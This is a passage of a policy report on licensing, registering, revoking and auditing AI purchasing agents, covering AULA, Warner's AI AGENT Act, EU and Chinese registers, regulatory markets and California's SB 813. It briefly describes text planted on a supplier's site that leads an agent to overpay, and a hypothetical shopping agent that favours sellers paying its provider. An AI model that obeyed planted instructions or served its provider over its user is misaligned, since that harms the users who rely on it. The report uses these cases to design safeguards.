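For costly actions, the wholesaler could store nothing and check the registry every time. Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, which would add 2% to 5% to the working time of an agent that acts every six seconds. Ten thousand such agents would generate 100,000 checks a minute, a heavy but manageable load for a large online service. Checking every time would also make every purchase depend on the registry staying online.

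Someone has to pay for what the agent does during the delay. Blycha and colleagues explain that when a principal withdraws an agent's authority, the common law may still bind the principal to deals with people who had not heard of the withdrawal and reasonably believed the authority continued. The bakery might therefore have to pay for flour its agent ordered after the bakery withdrew permission. Contracts could settle this between regular trading partners, for example by treating a published revocation as notice from the time the registry records it. For strangers, Blycha and colleagues think the answer depends on legislation. A law that created agent licences would need a similar rule for orders placed after the licensing body had withdrawn a licence.

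### What happened with web certificates

Every secure website has a certificate, a signed statement that the site controls its address. A company or non-profit called a certificate authority signs it, and the visitor's browser checks the signature. Browsers do this billions of times a day, and Arbel and colleagues take this as evidence that a registry of agents could work at a similar scale. It is good evidence that signatures can be checked at that scale, but much weaker evidence that licences could be withdrawn, because revoking certificates has been one of the least reliable parts of web security.

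If a thief steals a website's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the site's certificate. For years, browsers could query the authority's server to check whether a certificate was still good. When the server did not reply, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would have made thousands of websites unreachable whenever a server failed. An attacker who could intercept a visitor's connection could also block the query, so the check tended to fail in the cases where it mattered. In 2012 Google decided that Chrome would stop making these queries by default and would instead receive a short list of important revocations with its updates.

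The industry has since relied more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 days by March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now also offers certificates that last 160 hours. An authority can decline to renew a short-lived certificate, which then soon stops working even if no browser checks its status.

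But an agent taking 10 actions a minute could take 96,000 before a 160-hour certificate expired. A purchasing agent's credential might need to last only minutes or hours. If each lasted five minutes, the provider's 10,000 copies would need 2.88 million new credentials a day. Software could issue these automatically, but if the licensing body's server failed for an hour, all 10,000 bakeries would be unable to order.

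A licensing body would also have to decide in advance what wholesalers should do when the registry does not respond. Browser makers chose to accept website certificates when the check for revocation gets no response. A wholesaler could accept small orders from regular customers and hold large or unusual ones until the registry was working again. This would limit the damage from an outage and give people less reason to cause one.

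### A valid credential can belong to a badly behaved agent

A supplier could plant text on its website that persuades the bakery's agent to pay double the market price for $1,900 of flour. The order would pass every check in the sequence above, because the agent holds a genuine credential, the order is within the credential's scope, and no one has complained yet.

Certification does not necessarily help buyers avoid such agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which sold privacy certificates to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often did no checks. A 2009 analysis found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. Certificates that are easy to get attract those who most need to appear trustworthy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how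 they work.

AULA is an attempt to connect the credential to what the agent does. Each agent would carry a "legal interlock", software that checks every governed action against the agent's instructions and contracts before the action goes ahead. The interlock would allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a responsible person, and would record the result in a log that nobody can alter without detection. When two companies' agents deal with each other, both interlocks would keep signed records, and a shared system would check those records for discrepancies.

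Some contract terms, such as a limit of $2,000 an order, are easy to check in this way because the answer is the same every time. A duty to act "as a good agent" is harder to check, so Blycha and colleagues pair it with a precise rule. In their example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must call its principal five times a day for instructions and buy nothing if no one answers. The interlock can enforce the calls. A person or a court would have to judge afterwards whether the agent behaved well in other respects, unless the parties have appointed an evaluator, either a human or another AI model, to judge each action as it happens.

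In the flour case, a rule against paying more than 10% above last month's price would have stopped the order, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. An AI evaluator might have noticed the price without such a rule, but it might also have read the same planted text and been misled by it.

The log would be most useful after the first failure. Under AULA, a breach, an unauthorised update or unregistered copying could each trigger the revocation of an agent's credential, which would also cancel the credentials of any helper agents below it. The system would notify counterparties directly instead of waiting for them to ask. Any counterparty that missed the notice would stop accepting the credential when it expired, so the expiry time sets the maximum delay.

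The wholesaler, however, would see very little of the agent's conduct. AULA's public registry would show that the agent is registered, that an identified person is responsible for it and that nobody has revoked it, but the detailed records would remain private to protect commercial secrets. An agent with three years of faultless purchases would look much the same as one that started yesterday, unless a licensing body read the private records and published a summary or limited what the weaker agent was allowed to do.

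AULA is also untested. Blycha and colleagues have yet to write the detailed message format agents would use to present their authority. They list empirical validation among the open questions and plan a simulation. For now, the paper offers a plausible way to enforce precise limits and preserve evidence, but much less assurance that an agent within its limits is acting well.

### Privacy

Checking a licence can reveal who is dealing with whom. If the wholesaler asks the registry about one agent before each order, the registry can learn who supplies the bakery and how often it buys. An older draft from the W3C Credentials Community Group raises the same concern about driving licences, since few people expect the issuer to know each time they show one at a door. Let's Encrypt shut down its service for checking the status of individual certificates in 2025, largely because the queries revealed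 which websites people were visiting.

The group's remedy was to publish the status of many credentials in one list. A wholesaler that downloads the whole list does not reveal which agent it is checking. The list has to be compact, though. At 300 bytes a credential, a list of 100 million would take up 30 gigabytes, but at one bit each it would take up 12.5 megabytes even before compression. A downloaded list also goes out of date, so the wholesaler has to trade freshness against its customers' privacy. Short-lived credentials avoid much of this conflict. The agent fetches a new one from the licensing body every few minutes, so the body learns that the agent is running but not whom it is dealing with.

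Pairwise identifiers stop suppliers from combining their records on a customer, but they also stop suppliers from noticing that an agent that cheated one of them is now approaching another. Chan and colleagues consider detecting such incidents across platforms one of the main uses of agent IDs. With pairwise identifiers, only the registry could make the connection, so suppliers would have to report incidents to it, and it would become an attractive target for thieves. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use leaked activity records to learn which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit, and therefore where to plant a malicious instruction.

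People who do not use agents could lose some privacy too. Hadfield and colleagues expect that some of these people will have to prove they are not AI agents. They recommend that identification systems collect little data and have clear rules on who may use the data and for what purpose.

### Wrongful revocation and appeals

A licensing body might suspend the product's licence by mistake, because it misread a log, blamed the agent for a fault in the wholesaler's system, or believed a false complaint from the provider's competitor. The suspension would leave 10,000 bakeries without their purchasing agent on the same day. Chan and colleagues leave open what recourse there should be when a certificate is mistaken, and proposals for agent licences have so far focused far more on stopping agents than on restoring them.

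Blycha and colleagues provide some protection. Contracts under AULA could give the other side notice and time to correct a breach before revocation takes effect, and could narrow an agent's powers where a complete stop would cause serious loss. But during three days' notice, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute could take another 43,200.

A simple calculation can help a licensing body to decide whether to suspend first and hear the provider afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that the complaint is justified, *H* the harm that immediate suspension would prevent if it is, and *L* the loss from suspending the agent wrongly. Immediate suspension is better on average when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when

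*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose a faulty agent would cost the bakeries and their suppliers $5 million before a hearing, while a wrongful suspension would cost $500,000 in missed orders and extra work. The licensing body should suspend the agent if it thinks the complaint has more than a 9% chance of being right. If it could prevent the same harm by restricting the agent to suppliers it had used before, and a mistaken restriction would cost only $50,000, the threshold would fall to 1%. Milder measures therefore let a licensing body act earlier and on weaker evidence. The numbers will usually be rough guesses, and a provider has an interest in exaggerating the cost of a wrongful suspension.

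The provider would need a quick way to challenge a suspension. At a minimum, the licensing body should give its reasons and the log entries it relied on when it suspends the licence, and someone who took no part in the decision should review it within a few days. Revocation, which is final, should wait for that review. A rule should also protect orders already placed, so that a bakery, for example, does not lose a delivery because its agent lost its licence an hour after ordering.

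Even after a successful appeal, wholesalers with a 24-hour store would go on refusing the reinstated agent for up to a day, because the delay applies to reinstatement as well as revocation. AULA's registry only adds entries, which makes tampering easy to detect but means that a mistaken revocation would stay on the record, followed by the correction. Its registrar would also refuse new registrations from a person whose agents had been revoked. The law would therefore have to state that a revocation overturned on appeal no longer counts against the provider, and require insurers and wholesalers to read the correction along with the original entry.

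## How would a government regulator run a register of agents?

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the closest thing to a detailed plan for a government register of agents. It would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, in charge of the register. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents their customers chose, including agents from rival companies, and the register is meant to keep out untrustworthy ones. Goodman hopes independent agents could find people better deals and help them avoid "dark patterns", page designs that push users into choices they did not intend.

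### The draft and the bill

Warner published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no other sponsor. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as pending. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and Warner would have to introduce it again.

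The text seems to have changed little in those three weeks. The official U.S. Senate record of S. 5051 shows the same title, 25-page length and federal statute references as the draft. These matches don't prove that every clause stayed the same, but Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill includes the draft's main parts: registration before access, recognised certifiers, a presumption that certified agents comply, duties for agents and a power to deregister providers. Finer details below, such as the 180 days for evaluation, come from the June draft.

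### Who must register

The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would register providers, not individual agents. A provider is any entity that operates or offers a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly given limited, revocable permission to deal with a large platform. The definition includes people who run an agent only for themselves, such as a hobbyist who connects an open model to her own shopping account, although the FTC would have trouble finding them.

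A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft covers consumer services such as shopping, social media and personal finance. The bakery's agent could therefore keep ordering flour from a regional wholesaler without registration.

### Entry on the provider's word

Suppose the provider of the bakery's agent launches a second product, a shopping agent for households that buys from a marketplace with 80 million US customers. The agent soon has 50,000 users, who each place three orders a week.

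The provider must register before the agent uses the marketplace's interface for agents. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation, in which the provider declares, without a prior check, that it meets the FTC's terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The draft doesn't require the agent to wait for that evaluation. Access depends on registration, and the 180 days start when the provider submits it. The draft therefore seems to let the agent begin work at once, in which case its users would place about 3.9 million orders before the deadline. Senator Mark Warner's office writes in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that certification bodies would "accelerate pre-vetting", so his staff may expect some checks to come earlier. The FTC could settle the matter in its rules, for example by limiting a new agent to 1,000 users and $100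 an order until someone has evaluated it.

The draft also does not specify a test of the agent, a standard for passing or a consequence if the evaluator misses the deadline. Senator Mark Warner put mandatory testing in a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which deals with the most advanced models before deployment. Yet his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a registry of "trusted AI agents", and CyberScoop's headline, *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, goes further by calling the list "federally vetted". Shoppers could reasonably take an entry as official approval when for the first six months it might be no more than a promise by the seller.

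The register entry belongs to the provider, so a change of model would not affect it, and the draft does not require providers to report updates. The draft relies on regular compliance assessments by the FTC and, for certified agents, periodic assessments by the certifier. If the provider replaced the shopping agent's model in the eighth month, the FTC might learn of it only from complaints.

### What a certificate would be worth

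Certification would be optional. The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and assess agents against them periodically. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that in a dispute the FTC would assume the shopping agent had met its duties and would need evidence to the contrary before it could act.

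How much this protects the provider depends on the available evidence. An invoice showing that the agent bought the wrong size of shoe is easy to produce. Evidence that it favoured certain sellers over several months is much harder to collect, so the presumption would probably decide such a case.

The draft bars the FTC from recognising a certifier that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. The rule is weak because a certifier could still get all its revenue from the industry it assesses. For example, it would qualify if three agent providers each supplied a third of its revenue. A certifier owned equally by three providers might also qualify, unless the FTC decided that one of them controlled it. The same body could evaluate a provider's registration and sell that provider a certificate. The draft leaves most of the supervision of certifiers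 to FTC rules.

### The agent's duties and its records

The duties resemble those of a trustee or a lawyer. An agent must protect the user's data and may not use it for advertising or profiling. It must follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and avoid reasonably foreseeable harm. It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, and it may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific consent. No contract or click on "I agree" can waive these duties.

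The draft places these duties on the agent itself, but it requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

Suppose that in the tenth month the shopping agent's provider starts to earn commissions from sellers. The agent buys a user a blender for $60 when another seller offers the same one for $50, because the $60 seller pays the provider $6 per sale. Warner's office says such affiliate links could be allowed if the agent does not put the user's interests second. This purchase does put them second, so it breaks the duty of loyalty.

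Proving it would be harder. The draft requires real-time records of "actions taken on the user's behalf", which the user can ask to see. The record would show that the agent paid $60 for a blender, but it might not include the $50 offer, because declining an offer is not obviously an action. A better rule would make the provider record the options the agent compared and any payment it received from sellers.

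Users can also direct the agent to delete records, and the draft sets no minimum period for keeping them. This protects privacy, but a user who uses an agent for fraud could have the evidence erased before the FTC used its own powers to demand it.

### When a platform may refuse the agent

The marketplace could block the shopping agent without waiting for the FTC. The draft lets it refuse the agent if the provider has not registered, if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or if the customer has withdrawn consent. A single large fraud might not count as "repeatedly", but the marketplace could still block the agent on security grounds.

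Each platform would have to set privacy and security standards for agents and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. If an agent failed to meet the standards, the platform could block it immediately. The platform would have to explain why to the provider, send the FTC a report and give the provider time to fix the problem, during which the agent could stay blocked. The draft bill sets this period at 14 days, but puts the figure in square brackets, which usually means it is not final. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted.

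Platforms could also limit how often agents send requests and charge for heavy use. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

The platform could probably shut off a dangerous agent faster than anyone else in the scheme, because it sees the agent's requests and controls the interface. But it may also sell its own shopping agent, which would give it a motive to find faults in competing ones. The published standards and the right of appeal are a sensible answer to this conflict, but they work slowly. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a small provider shut out for three months might go out of business before winning.

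### Removal, and what would happen next

In the blender case, users could complain to the FTC, which would investigate and could then deregister the provider. The draft requires the FTC to set up a complaint procedure but leaves the details, including any hearing, to later rules.

It is unclear how much misconduct would justify removal. Under one clause, the FTC must make rules for deregistering a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, a standard that a single bad purchase might meet. Another clause attributes violations to the provider, for deregistration, when they form a "pattern or practice". The difference matters for a product with many users. If the shopping agent made a mistake in one order in a thousand, it would make about 150 mistakes a week. The FTC would have to decide whether that was a pattern of violations or an acceptable error rate, perhaps by comparing it with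 how often people make mistakes when they shop for themselves.

Fines would be a milder alternative. Under the draft, a violation is a breach of an FTC rule, and each affected user counts as a separate breach. The maximum civil penalty per breach was $53,088 in 2025, so a violation affecting 1,000 users would carry a maximum of about $53 million. A court would normally impose much less, but the threat would be serious for most providers.

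Deregistration would end the provider's right to use the agent interfaces of large platforms, but its agents could still make purchases. The draft says that platforms "may" refuse an unregistered provider's agents, so a marketplace that wanted the sales could keep admitting them. The provider would be breaking the law. Hadfield would also penalise the marketplace for failing to check, but the draft does not. The agents could also keep buying from any shop with fewer than 50 million customers.

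The last weakness is that agents can use ordinary websites. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The bill relies on agents using a separate point of access, where platforms can check them. A deregistered shopping agent could sign in with its user's password and carry on, unless the platform recognised it as software.

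All 50,000 users would meanwhile need a replacement agent. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office promises that people will be able to change agents freely. The draft gives the new agent access to the platforms, but it does not require the old provider to transfer a user's preferences or purchase history.

### Who pays for a bad purchase?

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the provider. The bill does not specify who should bear it, or when an agent's purchase legally binds its user. Existing rules on unauthorised card payments help a little, but they fit stolen cards better than an agent that had permission to pay and used it badly.

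The draft would create a working group of the FTC, financial regulators and several government departments to develop proposals on harm caused by agents through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention consumers. Under its existing powers, the FTC could ask a court to order compensation for people injured by a violation, but only if it chose to sue. An honest mistake by a careful provider may not be a violation.

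A provider could register without showing that it can pay claims. The June draft requires no insurance, bond or minimum capital, and neither Warner's press release nor Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill mentions such a requirement. This makes entry cheap for small firms, which suits a bill about competition. It also means deregistration could leave victims worse off, because a thinly funded provider would lose income just as claims arrived. The FTC might therefore hesitate to remove a firm. A bond posted at registration would make that decision easier.

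### Registers that already exist in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams. Providers must enter their name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure will go into national registers instead. An agent that shortlists job applicants would have to be registered in the database, but a shopping agent normally would not.

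The provider must first have its system assessed against the Act's requirements. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and no official approves the entry. Removing an entry would not stop the system, because a national authority would still have to order the provider to withdraw it. The Act does require public authorities to check the database before they use a high-risk system, and forbids them to use one that is not listed. Private employers and banks have no such duty. Hadfield wants a broader version that would apply to all commercial buyers.

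These rules have hardly started to apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses described above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

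China's filing rules have been in force for longer, since 2022. A provider whose recommendation algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within 10 working days of starting the service. The provider submits the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. If the papers are complete, the regulator issues a filing number that the provider must display.

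Generative AI services of the same kind face a stricter process under measures from 2023. They need a security assessment, and in practice the authorities expect a successful filing before a public launch. A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. In one, the provider puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This process amounts to a licence for chatbots. But the tests deal largely with forbidden content, including political speech, so a wholesaler would learn very little from a pass about whether an agent orders the right amount of flour.

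| Register | What it records | Does entry depend on a test? | Does removal stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC register (a bill) | Providers of consumer agents. FTC rules would settle the details. | No. The draft allows self-attestation, with an evaluation within 180 days. | Only on large platforms, and only if they refuse the agent. |
| EU database (law, main duties not yet in force) | The provider, and each high-risk system with its purpose and market status. | The provider must assess the system, usually by itself. | No. An authority must order withdrawal separately. |
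| China's algorithm filing (in operation) | The provider, the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. | No. The regulator checks the papers. | No. The regulator has separate powers to penalise the service. |
| China's generative AI filing (in operation) | The provider, the model or service and its security assessment. | Yes. | The regulator can order the provider to suspend the service, and can have foreign services blocked. |

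The EU and Chinese registers list individual systems or services, so an official can at least see which product a complaint is about. The FTC's register would list providers, unless its rules required more. China also shows that a regulator can require a test before entry and still have a large market, although China has far more control over its internet companies than the FTC has or is likely to get.

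### Official work on agent identity

A marketplace can use a register of providers only if it can tell which provider an agent belongs to. The draft would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to identify open protocols or publish its own model standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status and for communicating a revocation in real time. NIST would have 180 days from the bill becoming law to do this. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that NIST could draw on the work of existing technical groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's basic standards.

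NIST had begun work in this area before Warner published his draft. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organisations could apply existing login and permission standards to agents. It concentrates on agents inside a company, where the system's owner already knows who deployed them. Identifying the deployer is harder for a marketplace that deals with strangers' agents. In the same month NIST started a wider initiative on standards for agents. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and tie it to a person or department that answers for it. Neither the United States nor Singapore has turned this work into a public register.

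Under the draft's timetable, the FTC would have the same 180 days to write its rules on verifying agents' requests, so it would be drafting them before NIST had settled the standards. The law would take effect no later than one year after enactment, even if the FTC had not finished its other regulations. In that case, the shopping agent's provider would have a legal duty to register but might have no procedure for doing so.

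## Could private bodies license agents under government supervision?

Hadfield and Jack Clark describe a "regulatory market" in which a government would license competing private regulators. It is still only a proposal. California considered something similar for AI in 2025 and 2026, but the law it passed sets up a voluntary scheme for approving auditors.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield begins with two problems. Governments know too little about AI to write detailed technical rules, and when they leave the details to industry, companies end up deciding how much risk the public should accept. A regulatory market would give the decision about risk back to the government and leave the technical work to specialists. For purchasing agents like the bakery's, it might work like this:

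1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one serious mistake in 10,000 orders. Hadfield's own examples include an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which must show that their methods can achieve the outcome. They can be companies or non-profits.
3. Every provider of purchasing agents has to sign up with one of them, and can choose the cheapest or the easiest to work with.
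4. The private regulator sets technical requirements for its clients and checks that they comply. One might want a person to approve every order above $1,000. Another might use software that compares each order with the bakery's past purchases.
5. The government measures how well each private regulator's clients perform. If they miss the outcome, it can suspend or withdraw the private regulator's licence, and the clients have to find another.

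Providers would have to sign up with a private regulator or face penalties, and a provider in good standing with its regulator would also be in good standing with the government. Hadfield wants competition among these regulators because good methods for testing and monitoring AI do not exist yet, and she expects the prospect of profit to attract investment in them.

The scheme depends on the fifth step. Suppose the limit is one serious mistake per 10,000 orders, and one private regulator's clients make two. A random sample of 10,000 orders would contain about two mistakes instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 200,000 would contain about 40 instead of 20, which would very rarely happen by chance. A government could afford to check this many flour orders, especially with software.

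A government could not check a private regulator's results in the same way when the harm is a rare disaster. Another of Hadfield's outcomes is that an AI model should not make it more likely that a non-state group develops a biological weapon. No government would wait for attacks to find out whether the regulator had achieved this. It would have to judge the regulator's test methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it lacked in the first place. Regulatory markets therefore suit agents that make many small transactions better than they suit the most dangerous models.

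### FINRA, a private regulator without competitors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation whose members are securities brokers, already regulates those brokers in the US. It writes rules for them and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion shuts a broker out of the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and oversees how it is run.

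FINRA and the SEC divide enforcement. Hadfield gives the example of FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires brokers to have a system for supervising their staff. FINRA takes action if a broker has no adequate system, and the SEC takes action if the broker breaks securities law.

FINRA shows that a private body can remove firms from a market under government supervision. But brokers cannot choose a rival regulator, although the original 1938 law allowed for more than one. The SEC also supervises FINRA by approving its rules, whereas the government in a regulatory market would look at results. Hadfield cites critics who think FINRA has become too much like a government agency to bring the benefits of a private regulator. The monopoly has an advantage, because a broker that finds FINRA too strict cannot switch to another regulator.

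FINRA's power to expel members has also been challenged on constitutional grounds. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a firm out of business without government review. A private body that licensed AI agents in the US could face the same limit. It might be able to suspend a purchasing agent at once, but it would probably need a government official to review the decision before it could permanently exclude the agent's provider.

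### California's first version of SB 813

SB 813, a bill by the California state senator Jerry McNerney, originally resembled a regulatory market. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the version of 26 March 2025, under which the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for auditing AI systems, collecting incident reports and deciding which updates needed a new certificate. Once designated, the organisation would have certified AI systems and decertified those that fell short.

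Certification would have been voluntary, with legal protection as the incentive. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer.

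Consumer lawyers, children's advocates and technology watchdogs opposed this shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad. Industry groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and wanted companies to have a role in the new organisations. TechNet, a trade association, preferred established standards bodies.

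The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. It told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one, and with so few candidates, the state would have found it hard to dismiss a bad one.

McNerney weakened the shield in April 2025 and later dropped it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill changed.

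| Version | What the private body would do | What an assessment would mean in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certify and decertify AI systems | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The same | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the victim can offer evidence against this |
| January 2026 | The same, under a new state commission | No special effect |
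| July 2026 | Assess systems against a voluntary "advanced safety standard" set by the commission | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed in September 2026 | Assess the risks of AI systems, with no power to certify | Relevant but not conclusive |

The bodies became "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the Chamber of Commerce's objection that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to oversee standards for every industry that uses AI. The final bill gave the commission's work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

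### The law that California passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Assembly had passed it by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate without opposition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating and removing IVOs, and it has no deadline for designating the first one.

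GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and explain its measurements and methods
- has enough staff with technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
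- is independent of the companies it assesses.

The words "in operation" mean that an IVO should be able to examine the bakery's agent after launch as well as before.

An IVO may charge the provider a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, so the provider can't offer a bonus for a favourable report. The provider can still hire a different IVO next year if it dislikes this year's report.

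The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover six grounds: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. All six concern the IVO's own behaviour. The March 2025 version of the bill would also have let the Attorney General remove a body if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That was the bill's closest equivalent to Hadfield's test of outcomes, but the signed law has no such provision. If an IVO kept good records and followed its methods but repeatedly missed dangerous agents, the agency would have to argue that it was incompetent in order to remove it.

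Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the legislature will receive no reports before 2029.

The law does not create a licence for AI agents. Nobody has to hire an IVO before offering an AI system in California, and an IVO that finds a dangerous agent cannot stop it. The law also does not create a certificate that a wholesaler could look up before accepting an order.

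### Why would a provider pay for an assessment?

Suppose the bakery's provider also sells an agent that controls ovens. Its faults cause ten fires a year, each leading to a lawsuit for $200,000. If the provider loses half of these lawsuits, it pays $1 million a year.

Under the March 2025 version, a certificate would have saved the provider the whole $1 million. The provider would then have had no financial reason, at least from lawsuits, to prevent any of the fires. This was the Senate committee's main concern about the shield.

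Under the signed law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. If it lowered the chance of losing each case from 50% to 45%, it would save the provider $100,000 a year, so a $150,000 audit would not pay for itself on that basis alone. If the audit also helped the provider prevent one fire a year, the total saving would rise to $190,000. The weaker incentive is better because the provider gains most when the audit makes its agent safer.

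The lawsuit clause makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with a standard identified under the law, but it does not mention whether the system did well or whether an IVO did the audit. A court would presumably want to see the findings too, and they could hurt the provider. If the auditor had warned that the ovens overheated and the provider had done nothing, the victims' lawyers would use the report against it. A provider with doubts about its agent might therefore prefer not to seek an audit.

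TechNet complained about a lack of clear incentives as early as January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who is more hopeful, told CIO Dive that audits could increase trust in AI among the businesses that use it, and that the California laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. A wholesaler or a hospital could already require an assessment in its contracts. But the law gives small providers little reason to pay for an assessment if their customers do not ask for one.

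### The register of AI auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, has more force, but it applies to the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

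Registered auditors will pay an annual fee and display their registration number in advertisements. They must give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. They may not audit a company if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not punish employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. The public can report misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

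The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they take part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board will investigate.

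The registry could be expensive for a small profession. The agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover this, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that more easily than small specialists, which would reduce the competition that a regulatory market needs.

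From 2029, anyone who audits the bakery's agent for compliance with Californian law will have to register with the state, but the agent's provider will not. This registration is close to a licence, because auditing without it will be illegal and an auditor can lose it for misconduct.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois is set to go further than California by making audits compulsory for some companies. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker had signalled by July that he would sign it. The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. In its letter opposing SB 813, TechNet mentioned a proposal for IVOs in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut, SB 5, and warned that companies could face conflicting requirements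 in different states.

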